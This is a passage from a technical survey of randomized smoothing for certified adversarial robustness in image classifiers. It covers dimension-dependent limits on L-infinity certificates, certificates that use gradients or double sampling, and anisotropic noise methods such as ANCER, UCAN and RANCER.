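Hayes used the KL divergence to find a similar decline for noise with density proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^p) in each coordinate. For p = 4, the divergence depends on the L2 length of the attack as well as its L4 length, and the L2 length can be d^(1/4) times larger, which is a factor of 20 on ImageNet. Hayes's result only shows that one particular certificate gets weaker, but the result of Kumar and colleagues rules out the possibility that a tighter certificate for the same noise could do better.

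### Any additive noise

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that correlating the noise across pixels does not get around these limits. Correlation can make the noise much wider in the direction where all pixels change together, but an attacker can instead raise some pixels and lower others. They proved that no additive noise can be wide enough in all of these directions without being very large.

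They consider noise that protects every base classifier against Lp attacks of size r whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a margin m. Their proof has four steps.

1. The total variation between the noise and the shifted noise must be at most m for every allowed shift. Otherwise some base classifier would lose its lead.
2. Consider the noise along the direction of one shift. An interval as long as the shift can hold at most a share m of the probability, because the shift would move all of that probability out of the interval. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/m such intervals.
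3. The L-infinity ball has many corners at right angles to each other. In four dimensions, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are an example. A shift to any corner has L2 length r√d, so the noise needs a spread of order r√d/m in each of these directions. By Pythagoras's theorem the squares add up, and the average variance per pixel is at least of order r²d/m².
4. The defender might still put most of the noise on a few unimportant pixels. To rule this out, remove the pixel with the highest variance and apply the argument to the rest. Repeating this shows that at least 99% of the pixels need a large variance.

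For p above 2, the required variance grows as d^(1−2/p), which is √d against L4 attacks and d against L-infinity attacks. At p = 2 it does not need to grow, which is why Gaussian smoothing works well against L2 attacks on large images.

Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an L-infinity radius of r is almost as hard as certifying an L2 radius of r√d. The usual method of dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best possible, apart from constant factors.

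Those factors are large. For L-infinity attacks, the theorem requires

σ² ≥ (r²d/800) · (1 − m)/m².

Suppose a defender wants to certify 8 brightness levels on ImageNet for inputs with ρ = 0.75, a margin of 0.5. The theorem requires σ to be at least 0.61, a noise level that many ImageNet classifiers can handle, while Gaussian noise needs σ = 18. The proof shows how the noise must grow with d, but it doesn't rule out noise much better than Gaussian at the size of a real image.

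Blum and colleagues also state that noise that is independent in each pixel must be heavy-tailed. Their inequality doesn't support this, because it bounds the probability of large values only at some point in the tail, not throughout it. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d satisfies the inequality and gives the required protection.

### Noise that may depend on the input

Yang and colleagues allow the defender to use a completely different noise distribution at every input. Write Q_x for the distribution of noisy copies of x. With this much freedom, a defender could use the same distribution everywhere, which would make the prediction constant and perfectly robust. The theorem therefore has to require that the smoothed classifier can still tell some images apart. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

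- **Robustness.** If a class has probability at least 1/2 + s at x, it has at least 1/2 at every point within distance r of x. This must hold for every base classifier.
- **Accuracy.** For any two points at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives a class probabilities that differ by at least b.

The accuracy condition only requires the noise to leave enough information to distinguish two distant points with the best base classifier for that pair. The classifier doesn't have to be correct on real images. In the L-infinity norm, changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 is enough to make two images distant. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, such a pair has b = 0.68.

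The theorem states that a useful scheme for L-infinity attacks must have

r ≤ K(s/b)^(1/4)/√d,

where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension.

### The proof by cotype

A smoothing scheme turns each image x into a distribution Q_x. The proof treats this as a map from the space of images, with L-infinity distance, to the space of distributions, with total variation distance. The two conditions limit how much the map can distort distances, but the spaces have such different geometry that some distortion is unavoidable.

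**Nearby images have similar distributions.** If two images are within distance r, the robustness condition implies that a region with probability 1/2 at one has probability at most 1/2 + s at the other. The growth function between the two distributions is concave, so its gain at 1/2 is at least half its largest gain. The largest gain is the total variation, which is therefore at most 2s.

**Distant images have different distributions.** By the accuracy condition, the total variation between them is at least b.

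**A linear map with limited distortion must then exist.** The map from images to distributions may not be linear, which makes it hard to analyse directly. Taking the square root of every total variation gives distances that fit inside a Euclidean space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one. Theorems by Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn from 2018 then guarantee a linear map from the images into a finite-dimensional space whose distances are close to L1 distances. The distortion of this linear map, its largest stretch divided by its smallest, is at most a constant times (s/b)^(1/4)/r.

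**Cotype limits such a map.** Take any vectors x₁, …, xₙ, give each a random sign, and add them up. A norm has cotype 2 with constant C if the average size of the sum always satisfies

average of ‖±x₁ ± … ± xₙ‖ ≥ √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²)/C.

For the L1 and L2 norms, and for the nearly-L1 distance of the target space, C doesn't depend on the dimension. For the L-infinity norm, C grows with the dimension. On CIFAR-10, for example, we can take 3,072 vectors that each change a different pixel value by 1. Whatever their signs, their sum changes every pixel value by 1, so its L-infinity size is still 1. The square root on the right is √3072 ≈ 55, so C must be at least 55. In d dimensions, this lower bound is √d.

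A linear map with distortion D can reduce C by at most a factor of about D. Reducing C from √d to a constant therefore requires distortion of at least order √d. The distortion is also at most of order (s/b)^(1/4)/r, so the radius r can be no larger than the theorem states.

This happens because each single-pixel change has to move the distribution noticeably. When thousands of these changes combine, their total movement in a space like L1 must be at least √d times larger than that of a single change, yet the L-infinity distance between the images is still only 1. A small L-infinity change can therefore move the distribution a long way.

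The same proof works for any norm, with that norm's C in place of √d. For Lp norms with p above 2, C is d^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives the same rate as Kumar and colleagues' theorem. For L1 and L2, C is constant, so the radius need not shrink as the dimension increases, but it cannot grow. Yang and colleagues note that their L1 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were similar in size. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate in all of these norms.

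### Limits of the cotype theorem

The theorem covers more kinds of noise than the other two, but a narrower range of votes. The proof requires s/b to be at most 1/162. Since b cannot exceed 1, this limits the result to inputs with ρ below about 0.506. For Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and single-pixel changes, the limit is 0.504. Yang and colleagues summarise their result without this restriction, but the proof gives no upper bound on the radius for an input with ρ = 0.99. The theorems of Kumar and Blum and their colleagues cover such inputs, but only for additive noise with the same distribution at every input.

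The accuracy condition is also stricter than Yang and colleagues' description of it as very mild suggests. For L-infinity, it requires the noise to preserve changes to a single pixel, which an image classifier rarely needs. If a defender uses Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d, the L-infinity radius stays constant as images grow. The noise hides single-pixel changes, so the scheme isn't useful by the definition, but two images that differ in most of their pixels remain as easy to tell apart as before. Cohen and colleagues described the same effect for enlarged images, where averaging neighbouring pixels removes the extra noise.

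Current classifiers cannot take full advantage of this. Certifying 8 brightness levels on ImageNet at ρ = 0.99 needs Gaussian noise with σ = 5.2, and in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy was already only 44% at σ = 1. ImageNet photographs contain finer detail than CIFAR-10 images and belong to many more classes, so the classifier cannot simply average the extra pixels as if they were copies.

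### A misleading bound for L2

In the following year, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, appeared to extend the bad news to L2 attacks. Their theorem covers any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it, the L2 radius satisfies

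R < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(ρ/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ(a) is the probability that a noise vector has L2 length below a. The proof again picks one base classifier and one attack. This time, the classifier's decision region is a cone-shaped sector of a ball.

For noise with a fixed σ, the length Ψ⁻¹ grows as σ√d, which cancels the bound's factor of 1/√d. The bound therefore doesn't force the certified radius to shrink as images grow, although Xia and colleagues describe it as doing so. At ρ = 0.99, the bound for Gaussian noise is 5.15σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.02σ on ImageNet, while the certified radius is 2.33σ on both. With 100,000 samples, a Gaussian certificate cannot exceed 3.8σ, so the bound never limits it.

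The graph on the poster by Wu and colleagues shows a radius that falls with d because they set σ to 1/√d, which makes the noise shrink as the image grows. On ImageNet, its standard deviation would be 0.66 brightness levels per pixel value, far less than anyone uses for smoothing.

For spherical noise and L-infinity attacks, the bound has a factor of 1/d instead of 1/√d. After the same cancellation it becomes about 5σ/√d, which agrees with the other results.

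Xia and colleagues proposed reducing the supposed L2 decline by splitting each image into two smaller images of alternate pixels, smoothing each one separately and adding the votes. Their method is unrelated to the later dual smoothing method that predicts σ for each image. If both halves have the same ρ, the radius is √2 · σΦ⁻¹(ρ), so the gain over ordinary smoothing is at most a factor of √2 for a given ρ, whatever the dimension. However, the base classifier receives only half of the pixels, which tends to lower ρ. For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, the two effects cancel exactly. Xia and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy and larger certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that neighbouring pixels are similar enough for real networks to lose little from the split.

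### Ways around the limits

The L-infinity theorems limit how the radius changes with dimension, but they do not rule out better constants. At ρ = 0.99, the Chebyshev limit is three times the Gaussian radius, and the constants of Blum and colleagues leave a larger gap. A modest gain would matter on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian radii are already several brightness levels. On ImageNet, tripling the radius in the example would still certify only 2.3 levels.

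All the theorems also assume the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. Their proofs use base classifiers built to fail, such as one that reacts only to the sum of the pixel values. A defender who can rule these out may certify larger radii. Lee and colleagues did this against L0 attacks using the structure of a decision tree. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs change can certify L-infinity radii without any noise.

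It is less clear whether having many classes helps. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for two classes, but it also applies to current certificates for more classes, because these bound the top class and the runner-up separately. A certificate that used all the class probabilities together might avoid the theorem's limit, but nobody had found one that did.

A defender can also measure more than ρ. The full-information certificates of Dvijotham and colleagues use the distribution of the base classifier's scores, but Yang and colleagues say these certificates take 100 times as much computation as those based on ρ alone. Double sampling, which uses a second probability, can certify an L2 radius that grows as √d if the base classifier is accurate enough near the image, and Shu and colleagues later improved the constant. Dividing that radius by √d gives an L-infinity radius that doesn't shrink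 as the image gets larger.

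## 2020–2024: certificates that use more than one probability

A real network rarely resembles the worst base classifier with the same ρ, and a second measurement can rule that classifier out. The full-information f-divergence certificates used the base classifier's scores for this, but two later methods need only its class labels.

### How a second measurement changes the worst classifier

In the optimisation problem of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses a classifier h to minimise the shifted vote ∫ h π_v, subject to ∫ h π₀ = ρ. A second measurement adds another constraint, ∫ h m = c, where m is a known function and c is the measured value. Each constraint brings its own Lagrange multiplier, and the worst classifier now returns the predicted class wherever

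π_v(z)/π₀(z) < κ + μ · m(z)/π₀(z).

With ρ alone, the attacker compares the likelihood ratio with the same threshold κ everywhere. The second multiplier μ makes the threshold vary from place to place, which bends, splits or moves the boundary of the worst region. Chernoff and Scheffé extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma in this way in 1952.

An exact extra constraint never reduces the radius, but it doesn't always increase it. Suppose ρ = 0.9 under Gaussian noise, and the defender also measures the vote at half the standard deviation. With only the first measurement, the worst-case classifier is a half-space, and its second vote would be 0.995. If the defender measures 0.995, the half-space is still possible and the radius stays the same. Any other value, higher or lower, rules out the half-space and enlarges the radius.

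### The gradient of the vote

In 2020, *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, added the gradient of the smoothed vote to the certificate. This gradient describes how fast the top-class probability changes as the input moves. For Gaussian noise, it equals the average of h(z)z/σ² over the noise, so the defender can estimate it from the same votes used to estimate ρ, without differentiating the network.

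Against L2 attacks, the worst direction is directly against the gradient. Let u be the coordinate in that direction, in units of σ. The rule for the worst classifier now compares an exponential function of u with a straight line. These cross at most twice, so the predicted class occupies a slab a ≤ u ≤ b. The radius is rσ, where

Φ(b) − Φ(a) = ρ,

φ(b) − φ(a) = σ × (length of the gradient),

Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r) = 1/2.

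The published version has the sign of the second equation reversed. A half-space has the steepest possible gradient for its ρ. If the measured gradient is smaller, some of the other classes' region must lie behind the input, where the attack moves away from it. The L2 radii, in multiples of σ, are:

| ρ | Steepest possible gradient | Half as steep | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
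| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 |

The first column is the ordinary Gaussian radius.

A steep gradient can help against other attacks. If the gradient is as steep as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space, and only movement against the gradient matters. An L1 attacker's best option is to change a single pixel value. If that pixel value's entry in the gradient is a tenth of the gradient's length, the attacker has to move ten times as far as one moving directly against the gradient, or 12.8σ at ρ = 0.9.

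Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that all the derivatives together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier completely, because its Taylor series converges everywhere. The negative theorems for L-infinity therefore cannot extend to certificates that use every derivative, though the practical method uses only the first.

### Estimating the gradient

Estimating every entry of the gradient would take about 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, and the L1 certificate also needs its largest entry.

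Mohapatra and colleagues estimate the squared length of the gradient by averaging two independent batches of samples separately and taking the dot product of the two averages. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so they largely cancel. Squaring the length of a single estimate would give far too large a value, because the errors in all the coordinates add up. With 625,000 ImageNet samples, they would add about 0.060 to (σ × gradient length)², whose true value is at most 0.031 at ρ = 0.9.

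This still took 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, 1.25 million samples would take about 23 minutes per image.

Mohapatra and colleagues reused the networks of Cohen and colleagues and reported the gains as curves. On CIFAR-10, the L2 gain was marginal. The L1 gain was much larger, but certified accuracy remained below that of uniform noise. The gain was also large against L2 attacks confined to the red colour channel. The L-infinity certificate requires estimating the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of samples this takes grows in proportion to d. Even with 4 million samples per CIFAR-10 image, the improvement was small. The method is mainly useful to a defender who wants one Gaussian-smoothed classifier to resist several kinds of attack.

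### Double sampling

In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed measuring the top-class probability, ρ₂, under a second noise distribution. The second noise is used only for certification, and predictions still use the first, so the defender can choose a different second noise for each image without giving the attacker anything to exploit.

In principle, one well-chosen second noise is enough for the certificate to give the smoothed classifier's true radius. With two classes, if the second noise covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of them, ρ₂ is 0 or 1 and determines the whole region. However, the defender would have to know that region already to choose the noise.

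The practical choice is a truncated copy of the first noise, which leaves out all vectors longer than some length T. Inside the ball of radius T its density is ν times that of the first noise, where 1/ν is the share of the first noise that falls inside. Outside the ball it is zero. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is therefore κ + νμ inside the ball and κ outside, and the defender can find the two values separately:

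1. Search for the inner threshold at which the predicted class has probability ρ₂ under the truncated noise.
2. Search for the outer threshold at which the predicted class has the remaining probability, ρ − ρ₂/ν, outside the ball.
3. Compute the probability of the resulting region under the shifted noise, using the level set method of Yang and colleagues. The shift is safe if this is above 1/2.

Sampling gives only a confidence interval for each probability, so Li and colleagues search the two intervals for the pair of values that gives the weakest certificate. Using the lower end of both intervals would not always be safe, because a lower ρ₂ can make the certificate stronger.

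### When the radius grows with √d

The first noise is the singular L2 noise of Zhang and colleagues. Its parameter k is within 30 of the dimension d, so the lengths of the noise vectors vary widely.

The double-sampling theorem assumes that the base classifier returns the correct class everywhere within a distance T of the image, except perhaps on a set of zero volume. T is close to σ√d, the typical length of a Gaussian noise vector. For large enough d, double sampling then certifies an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. On ImageNet this is 7.8σ, while a Gaussian certificate from ρ alone can certify at most 3.8σ with 100,000 samples. The double-sampling radius converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ regardless of d, or 2.5 brightness levels at σ = 0.5. The proof as written needs d to be at least 25,000, which excludes CIFAR-10.

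The proof uses only the noise that stays inside the ball after the attack. In high dimension, a noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any given attack, so a shift of length r changes its squared length from L² to about L² + r². The vote is safe if the new squared length is below T² for more than half of the noise vectors. Under the singular noise, the median squared length is well below the average of σ²d, so r can be large. With k = d − 8, the median is 92% of the average and the radius can reach 0.29σ√d, so the theorem's constant of 0.02 is very conservative.

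On ImageNet, the lengths of Gaussian noise vectors vary by only about 0.2%. A shift of 0.2σ√d raises every squared length by 4% of σ²d, which pushes practically all of the Gaussian noise out of the ball. The same shift leaves 53% of the singular noise inside. Li and colleagues prove that if the base classifier is right only inside the ball, no certificate for Gaussian noise can grow as √d, because the smoothed prediction itself changes. The same holds for singular noise with a fixed k.

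The noise family therefore matters here, although the singular noise gave no advantage when the certificate used only ρ. Truncating Gaussian noise to a ball gives the defender little information, because the ball either contains very little of the noise or gives a ρ₂ close to ρ. Li and colleagues found only marginal gains from this truncation.

### Do trained networks meet the condition?

Networks cannot meet this condition exactly. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the ball around each image has a radius of about 194, and no two images are more than 388 apart. The balls around almost any two images therefore overlap, and a base classifier cannot return two different labels for a point in the overlap. The overlap is usually a tiny fraction of either ball, so a network could still come extremely close to meeting the condition.

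Sampling is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that ρ = 0.9 for an image and that all 50,000 samples inside the ball are assigned to the predicted class. At the confidence level Li and colleagues use, the lower bound on ρ₂ is 0.99985. The worst base classifier can place the remaining 0.00015 beyond a plane at most 3.6σ away, and a shift of that length moves half of the noise across the plane. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.6σ, however large the image. Certifying the 7.8σ that the theorem gives for ImageNet would take more than 10¹⁵ unanimous samples.

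Simulations by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. Sampling error quickly suppressed the √d growth, although double sampling still gave larger radii than ρ alone. They also simulated classifiers whose errors inside the ball become rarer as d grows but never disappear. The radius kept growing, but more slowly than √d.

They tested the condition on an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. The network classified 89 of 100 test images correctly without noise. For each of these, they tried 1,000 random perturbations at each distance, in steps of 10. For most images, the network was right almost every time up to some distance and wrong almost every time beyond it. This supports an approximate version of the condition, but 1,000 samples are too few to distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

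On that network, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius under singular noise. Training on singular noise gave better certificates overall, but it blurred the boundary between right and wrong answers, and double sampling then added much less. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling might preserve the boundary.

### Measured gains and cost

The main experiments used networks trained on the singular noise. On CIFAR-10, where the boundary was less sharp, the second noise was not truncated but had the same shape as the first and 80% of its noise level. Certified accuracies with ordinary noise training were:

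| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, ρ alone | CIFAR-10, double sampling | ImageNet, ρ alone | ImageNet, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.3% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| 1.0 | 18.9% | 20.6% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| 1.5 | 10.2% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Double sampling needs no extra runs of the network, because it divides the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two noises. On ImageNet, if the first 50,000 votes are unanimous, the procedure uses the remaining samples for ρ instead. The extra calculation takes about 5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 3 seconds on ImageNet, where sampling takes about 200 seconds.

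Double sampling consistently improves on using ρ alone, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well as singular noise with double sampling, or slightly better. Double sampling is also far from solving the L-infinity problem. With the best of their training methods, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 8.5% to 10.4% at L2 radius 3, which covers a change of two brightness levels to every pixel value.

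### The exponent of the noise

In 2024, Shu and colleagues proved that the √d guarantee for double sampling also holds for a range of exponents η below 2 in the singular density, usually with a better constant than for η = 2. A smaller η makes the lengths more skewed, so the median falls further below the average.

Trained networks gave the opposite result. The second column of the table below gives the radius, in multiples of σ√d, for a base classifier that classifies correctly everywhere within σ√d of the image, with k = d − 8. The other columns give the certified accuracies that Shu and colleagues measured on ImageNet with double sampling.

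| Noise | Ideal radius | L2 radius 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, η = 1 | 0.43 | 32.8% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Singular, η = 2 | 0.29 | 35.2% | 18.8% | 2.2% |
| Singular, η = 8 | 0 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 8.6% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 38.0% | 21.5% | 10.1% |

Short noise vectors cause both effects. If the base classifier is right throughout the ball, short vectors keep the sampled points that decide the vote inside it, even after a large shift. If the base classifier makes even rare errors there, the worst classifier can exploit the short vectors, as it does when the certificate uses ρ alone. Shu and colleagues attribute the reversal to networks that do not fully meet the condition. The 6.4-point gain they report over the original method comes from raising η from 2 to 8 at radius 3.25. As η rises, the noise behaves more like a Gaussian, and double sampling adds less to the certificate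 from ρ alone.

### Base classifiers with a known structure

A defender can exclude far more candidate classifiers by knowing how the base classifier works than by taking a few measurements of it. In 2019, Lee and colleagues used this knowledge to certify smoothed decision trees against L0 attacks. A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of simple tests on individual coordinates.

Suppose the inputs are zeros and ones, and the noise flips each with probability 0.2. A small tree returns another class when at least two of four coordinates are 1 after the noise is added. If all four are 0 in the input, the other class has probability 0.18. From ρ = 0.82 alone, the defender has to assume that one flip by the attacker could multiply this by four, to 0.72, and so cannot certify the prediction against even one flip. But for this tree, any single flip raises the probability of the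 other class to at most 0.41, so the prediction is safe.

Checking every combination of flips would take too long for a large tree, so Lee and colleagues used dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and combines the answers. Li and colleagues describe the result as exact for the given tree, not just for the worst classifier with the same ρ. The defender can also calculate the vote from the tree's tests, without sampling.

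This method has no equivalent for the networks used on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose decision regions are too complicated to enumerate. In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues tried a weaker assumption, that the base classifier first projects the image onto a known low-dimensional space. This improves both L2 and L-infinity certificates, but Li and colleagues note that it is hard to find a projection that removes enough dimensions and keeps the classifier accurate.

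## 2021–2025: noise that differs between pixels

Every noise distribution compared so far treats all pixels alike. Anisotropic noise is wider in some pixels or directions than in others, so a defender can add more noise where the base classifier tolerates it. A change of variables turns any certificate for ordinary noise into one for anisotropic noise, so no new theory is needed. The certified region is then stretched in the same way as the noise, and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

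### Stretching a certificate

Suppose that noise ε certifies every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, for any base classifier with top-class probability ρ. Let A be an invertible matrix, fixed in advance for all inputs. If the base classifier f has the same ρ under the noise Aε, the smoothed prediction cannot change under any perturbation with

‖A⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R.

To prove this, define a second classifier f_A(z) = f(Az). Since x + Aε = A(A⁻¹x + ε), we have

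f(x + Aε) = f_A(A⁻¹x + ε).

Smoothing f around x with stretched noise therefore gives the same votes as smoothing f_A around A⁻¹x with ordinary noise. When an attacker adds δ to x, the point A⁻¹x moves by A⁻¹δ. The ordinary certificate holds for any base classifier, including f_A, so the prediction is safe as long as the size of A⁻¹δ is at most R.

Each f corresponds to exactly one f_A, so a tight certificate stays tight. Adding a constant offset to the noise doesn't change the certificate either, because the offset can be included in the definition of f_A.

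If pixel i has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the certified region is an ellipsoid:

√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(ρ).

If pixel i has uniform noise between −λᵢ and λᵢ, the region is a stretched diamond:

Σ|δᵢ|/λᵢ < 2ρ − 1.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derived both regions by bounding how fast the smoothed probabilities can change. Hong and colleagues proved the general theorem for UCAN by the change of variables. They argue that this method gives tighter certificates, but the formulas are identical in these two cases.

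### Radius and volume

The earlier example of UCAN's volume measure used an ellipse that extends 0.5 units along one pixel value and 2 along the other. A defender gets this ellipse by taking noise that certifies a disc of radius R = 1 and scaling it by 0.5 and 2 along those axes. The ellipse has the same area as the disc, but its guaranteed L2 radius is half as large, and it reaches further than the disc in only 30% of directions. Its area includes many safe perturbations that an attacker free to choose any direction has no reason to use.

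Eiras and colleagues measure volume through what they call the proxy radius. For Gaussian noise it is

Φ⁻¹(ρ) · (σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d),

while the ordinary L2 radius is Φ⁻¹(ρ) times the smallest σᵢ. The d-th root keeps the numbers manageable, since a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 19 trillion times the volume in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues use the same quantity under another name.

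The two radii are equal when all pixels have the same noise. Otherwise the proxy radius is larger, so comparing one method's proxy radius with another's ordinary radius favours stretched noise. For example, at the same ρ, doubling the noise in half of the pixels raises the proxy radius by 41% and leaves the ordinary radius unchanged.

The proxy radius also overstates protection against random perturbations. Suppose a defender scales the noise by 0.5 in half the pixels of a large image and by 2 in the other half. The proxy radius stays at 1, but the certified region extends only 0.69 in a typical random direction.

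Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter comparison, in which one certificate beats another only if its region contains the other's. An ellipsoid contains a ball with the same center if its shortest half-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. This standard is fairer because the winning ellipsoid still covers every L2 perturbation that the ball covers.

### Why extra noise rarely enlarges the ordinary radius

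Let σ_min be the smallest σᵢ. A defender can produce stretched Gaussian noise in two independent steps, first adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_min to every pixel, then adding Gaussian noise with the remaining variance, σᵢ² − σ_min², to each pixel i. If we treat the second step as part of the base classifier, the first is ordinary Gaussian smoothing at σ_min, so the L2 radius is σ_minΦ⁻¹(ρ), as before.

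The second step only discards information about the image, so it cannot improve the best possible base classifier. A real network might still benefit, for instance because the noise stops it from relying on unhelpful details. But in principle, stretching noise that is fixed in advance gives no advantage against L2 attacks.

UCAN's experiments with fixed noise fit this argument. Hong and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it:

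- **A preset pattern.** The noise is weakest at the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and grows with the square of the distance from the centre.
- **A learned pattern.** A small network with a constant input produces one noise map for the whole dataset. It trains together with the classifier, and the training objective rewards either a high average σᵢ or a high minimum.

Against L2 attacks, the learned pattern improved certified accuracy modestly when measured by ordinary radius and much more when measured by proxy radius. The preset pattern barely helped by ordinary radius and made CIFAR-10 results worse. Hong and colleagues explain that the learned pattern can put less noise on the important pixels and more elsewhere, which keeps the average noise high. Raising the minimum noise adds noise to the important pixels too.

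### Noise chosen for each image

The large published gains come from a different noise map for each image, which requires further conditions for the certificate to hold.

Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed stretch can do much worse than ordinary noise, because the decision boundary has a different shape around each image. ANCER therefore starts from the best equal noise for an image and adjusts each σᵢ by gradient ascent, aiming for a larger proxy radius without a smaller ordinary one. The table gives average certified radii for networks trained on ordinary Gaussian noise (L2) or uniform noise (L1):

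| Dataset and norm | Fixed equal noise | Equal noise chosen per image | ANCER, ordinary radius | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, L1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.51 |

In the last row, stretching doubled the average proxy radius on ImageNet but added almost nothing to the ordinary L1 radius.

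Stretching the noise looks better in the L2 rows. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 62% with noise that was equal across pixels and chosen per image to 77% with ANCER. But on a network trained to maximise its certified radius, accuracy at radius 1 fell from 40% to 34%.

A later version of *ANCER* investigates why optimising volume also enlarged the ordinary radius. It gives the equal-noise method 100 extra optimisation steps, so that both methods have the same number. The smallest σᵢ under ANCER was then similar to the σ of the equal noise, but the votes were much more one-sided, so the gain came from a higher ρ. This is consistent with the argument about fixed noise, because an optimiser with access to the image can search for noise that happens to favour the predicted class.

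*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) replaced the optimiser with a small convolutional network that reads the image and outputs a σᵢ and an offset for every pixel. The network was trained to keep the smallest σᵢ near a target, because only the smallest enters the L2 radius. The paper reports certified accuracy only by ordinary radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 55% at radius 1 and 45% at radius 1.5, compared with 22% and 14% for Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet at radius 2.5, it was 34% compared with 15%.

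Hong and Hong suggest that much of the improvement comes from the offset, which can move an image towards the centre of its class. An offset computed from the clean image in effect does part of the classification before noise is added. A fixed offset would be pointless, since the classifier could learn to compensate for it.

UCAN's third way of choosing noise follows the same design, with one network for the offsets and another for the spreads. Its certified accuracies against L2 attacks were:

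| Radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, proxy | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 82% | 62% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 77% | 74% | 58% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 68% | 61% | 50% | 54% |

The two CIFAR-10 columns cannot describe the same model. An image's proxy radius is never smaller than its ordinary radius, so a single model's accuracy by proxy radius could not be lower than its accuracy by ordinary radius, but from radius 1 onwards it is lower. Hong and colleagues probably trained separate models, one to maximise the minimum noise and one to maximise the average noise.

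Their comparison also understates ANCER's results. It lists 34% at radius 1 on CIFAR-10, which is from the network where ANCER did badly. ANCER reached 53% on the network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

### Rotated axes

With a separate σᵢ for each pixel, the ellipsoid can stretch only along the pixel axes. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, let it point in any direction. They compute the Hessian of the loss at the image, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction, and use its eigenvectors as the axes. An optimiser then chooses the amount of noise along each one, as in ANCER. CIFAR-10 certified accuracies against L2 attacks were:

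| Radius | ANCER, ordinary | Rotated, ordinary | ANCER, proxy | Rotated, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 48% | 64% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 11% | 29% | 36% |

Rotation improved results by four to seven points under both metrics. The ANCER figures here are far below those originally reported for ANCER, which reached 77% at ordinary radius 0.5. Rumezhak and colleagues probably used a network with very little noise, since their fixed-noise baseline certified only 1% at that radius. The table is therefore more useful for judging the effect of rotation than the best achievable accuracy.

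The method took 2.5 times as long as ANCER, and the defender has to store a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet photograph, the matrix would have 23 billion entries.

### Directions in which images barely vary

Wide noise along a direction hides the information the image carries there. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the images hardly differ in that direction. Infinitely wide noise has the same effect as removing the direction.

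Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, took this extreme case as their design. They find the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They keep the first p, add Gaussian noise to those p coordinates, and rebuild a full-size image for the classifier. If U is the matrix whose columns are the retained directions, the certified region is

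‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

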